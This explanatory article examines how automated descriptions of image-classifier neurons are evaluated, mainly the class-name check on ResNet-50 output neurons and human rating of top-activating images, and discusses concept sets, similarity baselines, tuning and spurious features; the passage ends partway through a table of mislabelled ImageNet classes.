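# How to check a neuron description: known class names and human ratings of top-activating images

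## Neuron descriptions and the two usual checks

A neuron description is a short text, such as "sea lion" or "stripes", for the kind of image that makes one unit of an image-recognition network respond strongly. Researchers first wrote these descriptions by hand, looking through images one neuron at a time. Since 2017, programs have produced them for whole networks, and people have begun to act on the results. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used their descriptions to find neurons that respond to human faces in networks trained on images with the faces blurred out. They also used them to choose which neurons to delete, targeting those that respond to text that accompanied certain classes only by coincidence. If a description is wrong, this kind of work flags or deletes the wrong neuron.

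### Neurons, activations and layers

ResNet-50 is a widely used network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it gives for an input. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per location, called a channel. Researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron and average its grid, so each image yields a single activation. Averaging loses the information about where in the image the response occurred.

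The final layer has 1,000 neurons, one per class. Training pushes the activation of the "sea lion" neuron up on photographs labelled as sea lions and down on the rest, and the network answers with the class whose neuron has the highest activation. Every neuron before that layer is a hidden neuron, and nobody assigned it a role. Researchers studying ResNet-50 commonly look at the ends of five stages, from "conv1" near the image to "layer4" just before the final layer. These have 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, and each channel counts as one neuron, which gives 3,904 hidden neurons in all. Neurons near the image tend to respond to colours and textures, and later ones to objects and their parts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reported this pattern in an older network, AlexNet. Some hidden neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

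To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activations. A common choice is ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, 50 for each class. The images that activate the neuron most strongly are its top-activating images, and most people who inspect a neuron look at the first 5 to 15. Even a perfect sea lion neuron should respond to only 50 images in the ImageNet set, or 0.1% of them.

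### How programs write the descriptions

The earliest automated method, Network Dissection, uses a dataset called Broden, in which most images are labelled pixel by pixel for objects, parts, materials and colours. The program marks the image locations where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and picks the concept whose labelled area overlaps most with the marked area. INVERT, which Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, needs labels only for whole images. It searches for the concept, or the combination of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best separates high activations from low ones. It scores each candidate by the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, INVERT returned "recreational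 vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" with a probability of 0.96.

Both methods fail on anything the labels leave out. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) replaced the labels with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well any text fits any image. Their program scores every word in a concept set, by default the 20,000 most common English words, against every probing image, then gives the neuron the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argued that one word is often too little, and described a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations across the whole probing dataset. The description of one ResNet-50 neuron begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

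Other methods produce free-text descriptions. To build MILAN, the method behind the face and text findings above, Hernandez and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that most activated a neuron and asked what the regions had in common. They collected answers from three people for each of about 20,000 neurons and trained a captioning model on the answers. To describe a new neuron, MILAN searches for text that is probable given the neuron's regions but improbable for neurons in general, which penalizes catch-all phrases.

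*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that requires no training. An existing model captions the neuron's top-activating images, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate. The method chooses among the candidates by how strongly their pictures activate the neuron and how closely those pictures resemble the original top-activating images.

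MAIA takes this further by giving a vision-language model tools to run its own experiments (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). The model can retrieve the top-activating images, generate new ones, edit them, and record how the neuron responds. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that must settle on a description after 25 rounds.

INVERT and Linear Explanations describe a neuron using its activations on the whole probing dataset, while MILAN uses 15 images and CLIP-Dissect, in its standard setting, uses the top 100 out of 50,000. Showing people the top-activating images therefore tests a MILAN or CLIP-Dissect description on much the same kind of evidence that produced it.

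### What a description claims

Describing a neuron as "sea lion" means that its activation is high on images that contain sea lions and low on images that do not. People easily forget the second part. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) state formally that a description should be a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the neuron's activation. They call such descriptions input-based.

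An output-based description instead describes how the network's output changes when the neuron's activation changes. This can differ from a description of the inputs that activate the neuron. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a language model feature (a neuron or a similar internal unit) that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. Together, the two observations suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither reveals alone.

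Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the two claims separately. To test the input side, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. To test the output side, they amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked another model which of the three sets of text fitted the description. Descriptions based on top-activating texts typically did better on the first test than descriptions based on the words that the feature promotes, but generally did worse on the second.

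In an image classifier, the gap is smallest in the final layer, where a neuron's activation is the network's score for a class. For a hidden neuron, the two claims need separate evidence, and the usual checks on image networks test only the claim about inputs.

### The activation list and the concept-label list

Testing an input-based description on images comes down to comparing two lists. One holds the neuron's activation for each image in the probing dataset. The other holds the concept labels, which record for each image whether the thing named in the description is present. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images and an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets:

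| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neuron activates** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label for "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label for "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label for "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label for "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only "pet" matches the activations on all six images. "Animal" is too broad, but the error shows up only on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Someone who looks only at the three images that activate the neuron will miss it, because "animal" fits all three. "Dog" is too narrow, but the error shows up only on the cat. Someone who tests the neuron only on pictures of dogs will miss it, because the neuron activates on all of them.

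Real lists are longer, and their activations are graded, so researchers either use the raw numbers or count some top share of them, say 5%, as high. Concept labels may come from an annotated dataset, human raters, a model such as CLIP, or an image generator. An image from a generator counts as containing a sea lion because someone prompted the generator for one. With human raters, the label can be the fraction of people who saw the concept in the image.

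Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluations of 19 earlier studies into this scheme. They differed in the formula that compares the lists, the source of the labels, the probing images, and whether the entries stood for whole images or smaller pieces such as pixels. The researchers add that a description should be tested on different images from those used to write it, because it can fit the original images by accident.

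### The two checks

The class-name check uses known class names instead of the lists. A researcher runs a description method on the final-layer neurons as if their roles were unknown and compares each description with the name of the neuron's class. The class-name score is either the share of neurons whose description is exactly the class name or a measure of similarity in meaning, which gives partial credit for a near miss. Exact matching makes sense only if the method chooses from a concept set that contains the class name. Oikarinen and Weng proposed the check in the CLIP-Dissect paper, released in 2022 and published at ICLR in 2023. They wanted an alternative to human rating, which takes people's time and usually covers only a few of the most highly activating images. The class name, by contrast, describes the neuron's actual role. CLIP-Dissect outscored the older methods on the check,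 and later papers adopted it.

In the other check, human raters see a neuron's top-activating images next to a description and judge whether the two match. In 2017, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether the phrase described most of them, yes or no. Oikarinen and Weng showed 10 images, and in their larger study raters answered on a five-point scale. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, human rating of top-activating images is perhaps the most common way to evaluate neuron descriptions. It is appealing partly because only those images need concept labels, and 10 images are just 0.02% of a probing dataset of 50,000.

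Both of these checks for image networks have counterparts for language models. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, sort the evaluations used for language models into five families, including semantic similarity to a known concept and human evaluation.

The class name gives a correct description for an output neuron, but we already know that the sea lion neuron should respond to sea lions. Descriptions are useful for hidden neurons, which have no known correct description to check against. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that every neuron even has a single correct description, since some are polysemantic and others respond to graphical patterns that have no name. People therefore judge the descriptions of hidden neurons, usually by looking at a handful of images that activate the neuron most strongly.

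A neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, shows how that can go wrong. CLIP-Dissect described it as "underwater". Oikarinen and Weng think it more probably responds to blue, and they note that the people who described it for MILAN's training data made the same mistake. Underwater photographs are mostly blue, so both descriptions fit them. To tell the two apart, a rater would need to see blue images without water and the neuron's activation on each.

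## Scoring a description against the class name

The class-name check avoids the uncertainty of judging descriptions of hidden neurons like the "underwater" one, because the researcher knows the right answer. Most of the work is deciding which descriptions count as close to the class name.

### The procedure

Researchers first pick a classifier whose classes have names, usually ResNet-50. Some also use ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photos of 365 kinds of scene, such as attics and highways.

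The researcher then runs a probing dataset through the network and records the activation of every final-layer neuron on every image. A final-layer neuron yields only one number per image, which is a problem for methods that use where in the image a neuron responds. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) left MILAN out of their final-layer comparison because it describes the most active regions of images, and a final-layer neuron has no regions. Oikarinen and Weng did run MILAN on final-layer neurons, where it may have been at a disadvantage.

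Next, the description method gets the images, the activations and the concept set (if it uses one), but not the list that pairs neurons with classes.

Last, the researcher compares each description with the class name and averages the result over the neurons. The researcher also needs to report how many neurons got a description. Hoang and colleagues applied their own method and an older one, FALCON, to the first 100 final-layer neurons of ResNet-50. Their method described 99 of them, while FALCON, which skips neurons it cannot interpret, described 11. An average over those 11 would be of little use for comparing FALCON with a method that attempts every neuron.

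### Exact matches

The share of exact matches is easy to understand, but it is harsh on free text. Hoang and colleagues showed GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, a grid of 36 strongly activating images for each neuron and asked what they had in common. These are the answers for the first ten ImageNet classes:

| Class name | Description |
|---|---|
| tench | people holding fish |
| goldfish | goldfish |
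| great white shark | sharks |
| tiger shark | sharks |
| hammerhead | sharks |
| electric ray | spotted creatures |
| stingray | stingrays |
| cock | red combs on chickens |
| hen | chickens |
| ostrich | flightless birds with long necks |

One description in ten matches the class name exactly, or two in ten if a plural counts. Most people would score the descriptions more generously. Exact matching gives the same zero to all of the following, though they differ in quality. "Flightless birds with long necks" describes ostriches fairly well, and "chickens" is true of hens. "Sharks" is true of three different classes but doesn't help a reader tell those three neurons apart, and "spotted creatures" is nearly useless.

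Lists of words are also hard to score. For the neuron of the harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, FALCON returned "people, person, harvestman", while Hoang and colleagues' method returned "spiders". FALCON's list contains the right answer along with two wrong ones. The answer "spiders" is strictly wrong, but much closer than "people". Evaluators have to decide in advance how to score such cases.

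Oikarinen and Weng avoid the problem by counting exact matches only where the concept set contains the class name. This excludes MILAN's free-text descriptions, and also Network Dissection on ImageNet networks, because Broden lacks the ImageNet class names.

Places365 allows a direct comparison because 267 of its 365 class names appear among Broden's labels. On the 267 ResNet-18 neurons for those classes, CLIP-Dissect got 155 exactly right (58.05%) and Network Dissection got 117 (43.82%). Both methods used the Broden images and chose from the Broden concepts, but only Network Dissection had access to the human labels on the images. That advantage for Network Dissection makes this one of the more convincing results for CLIP-Dissect.

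### Similarity of meaning

To give partial credit, researchers use a text encoder, a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors *a* and *b* agree in direction:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

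Oikarinen and Weng use the sea lion neuron as an example. CLIP-Dissect's default concept set contains only single words, so the method cannot return "sea lion", the exact match. Suppose that it returns "seal" instead, and that the encoder produces only three numbers per text. With invented numbers, "sea lion" might become (2, 1, 2) and "seal" (2, 2, 1). Both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.89. If the method had returned "boat", with the vector (1, −2, 2), the similarity would have been (2 − 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.44. Exact matching would count both answers as wrong, but "seal" gets the higher similarity score. The researcher repeats the calculation for all 1,000 neurons and reports the mean.

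Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per text, and they differ in which texts they place close together. Oikarinen and Weng use two encoders. One is the text half of CLIP, which was trained to give a caption a vector close to that of its image. The other is all-mpnet-base-v2, usually shortened to mpnet, which was trained on large collections of sentence pairs. The resulting scores are usually called "CLIP cos" and "mpnet cos".

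Bai and colleagues add a third measure, BERTScore, when they evaluate Describe-and-Dissect. BERTScore gives each word its own vector instead of using one vector for the whole text, pairs each word with the closest word in the other text, and averages the similarities of the pairs. If the description is "people holding fish" and the class name is "tench", "fish" should be similar to "tench", but BERTScore must also pair "people" and "holding" with "tench", which will probably lower the score.

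### Results on ResNet-50

With its default settings, CLIP-Dissect comes out well ahead of the two older methods under both encoders:

| Method | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.790 | 0.526 |

Which of the two older methods is the runner-up depends on the encoder. MILAN is ahead of Network Dissection by 0.015 under CLIP and behind it by 0.016 under mpnet, so reporting only one column would hide the disagreement.

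Text encoders often disagree in this way. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six of them, including mpnet, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For every two of these pairs, he checked which one each encoder scored as more similar. The encoders disagreed in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, depending on which were compared. CLIP's text encoder was not among the six, but it was trained on captions rather than sentence pairs, so there is no reason to expect it to agree better. A gap of 0.015 between two methods is therefore weak evidence if it appears with only one encoder. CLIP-Dissect's lead is larger and appears in both columns.

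### The concept set

The score of CLIP-Dissect depends heavily on the words it can choose from. Oikarinen and Weng kept the network, the method and the probing images (the ImageNet validation set) fixed and changed only the concept set:

| Concept set | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Broden's labels | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.766 | 0.470 |
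| 20,000 common English words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| the 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

A longer list of common words helps because it is more likely to contain the class name or a similar word. Replacing the common words with the class names raises CLIP similarity from 0.790 to 0.990 and makes 95.0% of the descriptions exact matches, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Both results are useful, but they measure different things. The 95.0% shows that CLIP-Dissect nearly always finds the right answer in a short list that contains it. With the 20,000 words, the method has to describe a sea lion neuron without the phrase "sea lion". This is closer to the situation with a hidden neuron, where nobody knows whether the list contains a good description. Switching from the 20,000 words to the short list raises the score from 0.790 to 0.990, which is more than twice the gap between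 CLIP-Dissect and MILAN. When two methods use different concept sets, a difference in their scores can therefore come from the lists instead of the methods.

### The probing images

Changing the images also moves the score. Here the similarity columns use the 20,000 words, and the last column gives the exact matches when the method chooses among the 1,000 class names:

| Probing images | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | Exact matches |
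|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.730 | 0.366 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 0.741 | 0.395 | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.790 | 0.526 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 0.790 | 0.523 | 95.4% |

CIFAR-100 contains very small photographs of 100 kinds of things, many unrelated to the ImageNet classes. With these images, CLIP-Dissect loses half of its exact matches. It does best with the ImageNet validation set, which covers every class and resembles the network's training images. Researchers studying hidden neurons cannot count on such a good fit, because there may be no collection with 50 clear examples of what a neuron responds to.

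Even so, 46.2% is surprisingly high. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. In two of these cases, it correctly named the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, where a person would have said "dolphin". The method doesn't need pictures of herons, because it only compares CLIP's scores with the neuron's activations, and apparently CLIP and ResNet-50 rank the dolphin pictures similarly by resemblance to a heron.

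Oikarinen and Weng consider this a strength, and it is one if the aim is to find the right name. It also means that an exact match does not require any image of the thing named. The short list of candidates makes an exact match much easier, because "little blue heron" only has to fit slightly better than the other 999 class names.

### Tuning on the test

The formula that compares activations with CLIP scores matters more than anything above. When Oikarinen and Weng used plain cosine similarity for this step, exact matches on the ImageNet validation set fell from 95.0% to 15.9%. They think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred formula, SoftWPMI, ignores weakly activating images and penalizes words that fit many neurons in the layer.

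An earlier version of that formula, WPMI, reached 87.0% exact matches, eight points below SoftWPMI. On mpnet similarity with the 20,000 words, however, WPMI was slightly ahead, at 0.530 against 0.526. Two variants of the same method can therefore differ clearly on one version of the check and hardly at all on another.

The researchers chose SoftWPMI because it did best overall on the final layer of ResNet-50, the same layer on which they compared CLIP-Dissect with MILAN and Network Dissection. They also set the number of images for WPMI to 28 because that worked best on those neurons. They did not tune MILAN or Network Dissection this way. The tuning probably raises CLIP-Dissect's score somewhat, although the choice among four formulas is unlikely to account for its whole lead. The Places365 result supports this, since it comes from a different network. A cleaner design would tune a method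 on the final layer of one network and report the score on another.

### Where the similarity scale starts

CLIP gives high similarities to almost any two pieces of text, so a CLIP similarity of 0.708 does not mean that MILAN's descriptions were 71% right. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) used the same version of CLIP to compare the ten class names of CIFAR-10, such as "airplane" and "cat", with 1,850 names from ImageNet. The average similarity was around 0.75, even though the great majority of the ImageNet names have nothing to do with any given CIFAR-10 class.

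The 0.75 baseline is higher than the scores of both Network Dissection and MILAN, but this doesn't mean they did worse than random words. Goodge and colleagues put each name into the sentence "This is a photo of a ...", and the shared words must have pushed the similarities up. Oikarinen and Weng appear to have compared the names and descriptions directly. The baseline for bare words may be a good deal lower than 0.75, but it is certainly far above zero, so almost any description would get most of MILAN's 0.708.

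CLIP-Dissect's results give a second estimate of how a wrong name scores. With the class names as its concept set, 95.0% of its descriptions were exact matches, each with a similarity of 1, so they contribute 0.950 to the average CLIP similarity of 0.990. The remaining 0.040 comes from the 5% of neurons given a wrong class name, whose similarity therefore averages about 0.80. The same calculation for mpnet gives about 0.49. Many of these wrong names were presumably near misses, such as one breed of dog for another, so these averages are not a baseline for unrelated words. They do show that CLIP similarity falls little for such mistakes. A method that gave every neuron a wrong name of this kind would score about 0.80, above CLIP-Dissect's headline result of 0.790.

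The mpnet scale is easier to interpret. Tacheny compared six encoders' cosine similarities for sentence pairs with human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Mpnet had the smallest average gap between the two, at 0.042. For an encoder called e5-base, the gap was 0.354, and pairs with a similarity near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.2. If mpnet's scale works the same way for short names as it does for sentences, MILAN's 0.279 means that its descriptions are loosely related to the class names, and CLIP-Dissect's 0.526 is about halfway up the human scale. This assumption is very uncertain, since class names are often one or two words long. Mpnet also agreed slightly less well than the other five encoders with people's ordering of the pairs, so it isn't necessarily the best choice for ranking which descriptions are closer.

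Tacheny corrects this by fitting an increasing function that converts each encoder's similarities into human ratings. After this correction, a score of 0.8 meant roughly the same thing for all six encoders. Applying it to neuron descriptions would require human ratings for a sample of descriptions and class names. The correction would put the scores in the CLIP and mpnet columns on a comparable scale. It would not resolve cases where the encoders rank two descriptions in opposite orders, because an increasing function never changes the order.

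A baseline is also useful because vague descriptions can score well. Bai and colleagues compared several methods with the human-written descriptions used to train MILAN, again by text similarity, and found that giving every neuron the same description, "depictions", beat all of the methods. They attribute this to the human descriptions, which are noisy and often disagree with one another, so a generic word is at least somewhat similar to all of them. Class names are much cleaner, but averaging similarities can still reward vagueness, so a constant description would be an easy control. Another control is to shuffle the descriptions among the neurons and score them again, which shows how much of the score doesn't depend on matching each description to its neuron.

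Using ranks instead of raw similarities avoids this problem. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), which studies a different type of network, uses CLIP to measure how closely the class names of CIFAR-100 are related. The raw similarities were biased and uneven, so the paper instead uses the rank of the other classes by their distance from each class. Similarly, a neuron description could be scored by ranking all 1,000 class names by their similarity to it and recording the rank of the correct one. A perfect method would average 1. Giving every neuron the same description, such as "depictions", would average exactly 500.5, because across the 1,000 neurons the correct name would occupy every rank once.

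### Descriptions without a concept set

Bai and colleagues report the class-name check for Describe-and-Dissect, but they compare it only with MILAN:

| Measure | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.708 | 0.760 |
| mpnet similarity | 0.279 | 0.459 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.829 |

They leave out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because they consider the comparison unfair. Those methods choose from a concept set that may include the class name or a closely related term, while Describe-and-Dissect and MILAN generate their own descriptions.

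The objection is reasonable, as the jump from 0.790 to 0.990 illustrates, but it is less convincing for the 20,000 common words, which nobody chose with ImageNet in mind. With those words, CLIP-Dissect scores 0.790 and 0.526 on the same neurons, higher than Describe-and-Dissect on both encoders. Describe-and-Dissect would have lost the omitted comparison, although human raters in the same paper clearly preferred its descriptions of hidden neurons.

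Part of the gap may come from style. Class names are short nouns, and so are the descriptions from CLIP-Dissect. The description "flightless birds with long necks" fits ostriches well but is in the wrong format, and text similarity cannot fully separate accuracy from format. One way to test this is to have a language model shorten every description to a noun before scoring it.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the check is not very sensitive to the quality of the text. Bai and colleagues replaced the image-captioning model with CLIP, which could only pick words from the list of 20,000. CLIP similarity fell only from 0.760 to 0.758, and mpnet similarity from 0.459 to 0.447. However, they noticed that single-word captions made the descriptions of hidden-layer neurons much less expressive.

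MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect differ by only 0.008 in BERTScore but by 0.180 in mpnet similarity. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether 0.008 is a small difference or whether BERTScores generally fall within a narrow range.

### The check in 2026

The check is still in use. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, present a method called SIEVE that sorts a neuron's top-activating images into groups, picks words for each group from a concept set, and discards words whose generated images fail to activate the neuron. They ran SIEVE and several older methods on the final layer of ResNet-50:

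| Method | Concept set | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden's labels | 0.707 | 0.326 |
| MILAN | none | 0.719 | 0.309 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | none | 0.760 | 0.437 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden's labels | 0.794 | 0.454 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.787 | 0.446 |
| SIEVE | Broden's labels | 0.785 | 0.445 |
| SIEVE | 3,000 common words | 0.791 | 0.455 |

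SIEVE scores higher than CLIP-Dissect with the common words and lower with Broden's labels, by less than 0.01 each time. These differences are too small to rank the two methods. When Ji and colleagues varied one of SIEVE's settings, the threshold for deciding that a neuron has a clear preference, SIEVE's CLIP similarity moved between 0.781 and 0.799, a range about twice as wide as the largest gap between the two methods.

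Scores differ even more between papers. For CLIP-Dissect with 3,000 common words, Oikarinen and Weng reported a CLIP score of 0.746 and an mpnet score of 0.416, while Ji and colleagues obtained 0.787 and 0.446 on the same network with the same probing images. With Broden's labels, the CLIP score rose from 0.739 to 0.794. Ji and colleagues do not explain the change. A table should therefore not combine scores from different papers unless someone has rerun all the methods together. In the rerun, MILAN again scored higher than Network Dissection under CLIP and lower under mpnet, so that disagreement was not specific to one run.

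The table also leaves out CLIP-Dissect's default list of 20,000 words. Oikarinen and Weng had already reported an mpnet similarity of 0.526 with that list, well above every result in the table. On this measure, using a longer word list raised the score more than using the newer method.

On a ResNet-18 trained to classify satellite photographs, SIEVE reached a CLIP similarity of 0.739, against 0.715 for CLIP-Dissect. Both had scored around 0.78 to 0.79 on Places365. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual viewpoint and texture of satellite images, which differ greatly from the pictures that image generators usually produce. Scores this low are the hardest to interpret without a baseline, because both are below the 0.75 that Goodge and colleagues found for mostly unrelated names.

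Ji and colleagues do not rely on the check for their main claim, because it cannot assess neurons before the final layer. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) omits the check and evaluates its method only on hidden neurons, using generated images and correlation. In this method, a language model proposes descriptions, an image generator illustrates them, and the neuron's activations on those images guide the next proposal.

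Class names can distort those evaluations as well. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that CoSy, a benchmark that tests descriptions with generated images, had added the ImageNet and Places365 class names to the concept sets of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The additions improved both methods' scores, so Zaigrajew and colleagues went back to the default sets. But INVERT's default set already consists of the ImageNet class names, and LINE begins its search from the same 1,000 names. On average, the language model proposes only about a quarter of LINE's final descriptions. In a class-name check of LINE on an ImageNet network, the right answer would therefore be among the candidates from the start.

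## What a good class-name score does not show

When the class names are on its list, CLIP-Dissect gives the exact class name for 95% of ResNet-50's output neurons. This score does not show that it would do similarly well on the network's 3,904 hidden neurons. Hidden neurons are often harder to describe than output neurons, and the class name is the wrong description for enough output neurons to matter.

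### Hidden neurons have no guaranteed name

A good class-name score does not show that a method can distinguish a neuron that detects zebras from one that detects stripes. Output neurons are trained to detect named classes, and most ImageNet classes are things one can photograph, so a method that always names the most prominent object will score well. Naming the most prominent object causes mistakes in early layers. CLIP-Dissect described one first-layer neuron in ResNet-152 as "zebra", although Oikarinen and Weng think it probably just detects stripes. It also missed that another neuron in that layer responds to white backgrounds. The class-name check can't reveal the confusion between zebras and stripes, because "zebra" is the correct description of the zebra class's output neuron.

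Hidden neurons closer to the output respond more to objects, but they rarely belong to a single class. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, so classes have to share neurons. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a neuron that probably responds to mountains. "Marmot" would be a poor description of this neuron, because it helps the network recognise not only marmots but also mountains, valleys, volcanoes, skis and alpine ibexes.

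Every neuron in the final layer has a short name by design, but some hidden neurons may have no short description. Oikarinen and Weng rated CLIP-Dissect's descriptions by hand, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a bad one, and the average was 0.655. They then looked for a cutoff on the method's own matching score above which the average rose to 0.75. About 22% of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 30% in ResNet-18 fell below the cutoff, and they call these neurons uninterpretable. These figures are rough because the 0.75 target is arbitrary, the neurons below the cutoff still averaged 0.53, and some of them may have a simple role that CLIP-Dissect failed to find.

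According to Bai and colleagues, Describe-and-Dissect tends to give generic descriptions, such as "patterned items", when a neuron is polysemantic. They also built a version that returns several descriptions, and for one neuron it listed polka dots and metal textures separately. The class-name check has only one right answer per neuron, so it does not measure this ability.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compared the quality of neuron descriptions across layers. It used an image generator to draw each description, then scored the description by the probability that a drawn image activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does, where 0.5 is chance. It tested 50 neurons in each of five layers of ResNet-18, including the output layer. Scores generally fell towards the early layers for all four methods, but by different amounts. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT stayed fairly high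 throughout, while MILAN and FALCON were often near chance. Some of the decline may come from the image generator, since a phrase like "white areas" is hard to draw.

The ranking of the methods also changed between networks. In the second-to-last layer of ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, INVERT scored 0.89 and CLIP-Dissect 0.78. In DINO, another transformer, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and INVERT 0.73. A single ranking from the final layer of ResNet-50 could not have predicted both results. DINO was trained without class labels, so it has no class neurons to run the check on.

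### What activates a class neuron

An output neuron's class name describes what the neuron was supposed to learn, which can differ from what it learned. Several groups have measured this difference.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it merely tends to appear alongside it. Fingers are a spurious feature of the class "band aid". To find such features, they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because people find the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. For each class, they ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer by their average contribution to the class neuron:

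contribution = average activation × weight into the class neuron

They kept the top five. Crowd workers then looked at five images that strongly activated each neuron, with the responsible regions highlighted, and voted on whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, and Singla and colleagues extended it to all 1,000. The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron to be spurious. At least one neuron was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. These counts depend on what people could see in a handful of images. When other workers checked whether the highlighted regions showed the same thing across a larger set of images, 96% of the core pairs passed, but only 87% of the spurious pairs did.

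An ordinary ResNet-50 can depend more on spurious features than on the object. For the class "drake" (a male duck), Singla and Feizi found that adding noise to image regions showing a spurious feature lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to the core regions lowered it by less than 5%.

That experiment shows that the network needs the surroundings when a duck is present, but not that the surroundings are enough without the duck. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where the surroundings are enough. About 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers collected photographs of feeders and red flowers with no hummingbird in them, and four different networks classified the researchers' examples as hummingbirds. Two of the pictures showed bees on the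 feeder, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, so a correct label was available. Graffiti had the same effect for "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

On each of those photographs, then, the hummingbird neuron had a higher activation than the other 999, although there was no hummingbird to see.

Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 features of this kind in 233 classes. For 100 of them, they gathered 75 photographs each that show the feature without the object, and compared these with test images of the class. ConvNeXt-L, a strong network trained only on ImageNet, gave the picture without the object the higher class probability in about one comparison in five. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet cut this to about one in eleven. The photographs were deliberately selected to be hard, because at least two of the four networks had to wrongly predict the class for each one. The results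 are therefore little guide to how often a random picture of a feeder would cause the error.

"Hummingbird" remains the best one-word description of the hummingbird neuron. "Hummingbirds, and the feeders they visit" is more accurate, but the class-name check would probably give it a lower score. The check gives higher scores to methods that report only a neuron's intended role than to methods that also report unwanted cues like the feeder, even though finding such cues is one of the main reasons to describe neurons.

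### Class names that do not match their images

Sometimes the answer key itself is wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, went through the classes and found many cases like these:

| Class name | Problem |
|---|---|
| tiger cat | the images include many tabby cats and tigers, which have their own classes |
| canoe | all the validation images show kayaks |
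| sunglass | the official definition is a lens for starting fires, but the images show sunglasses, which also have their own class |
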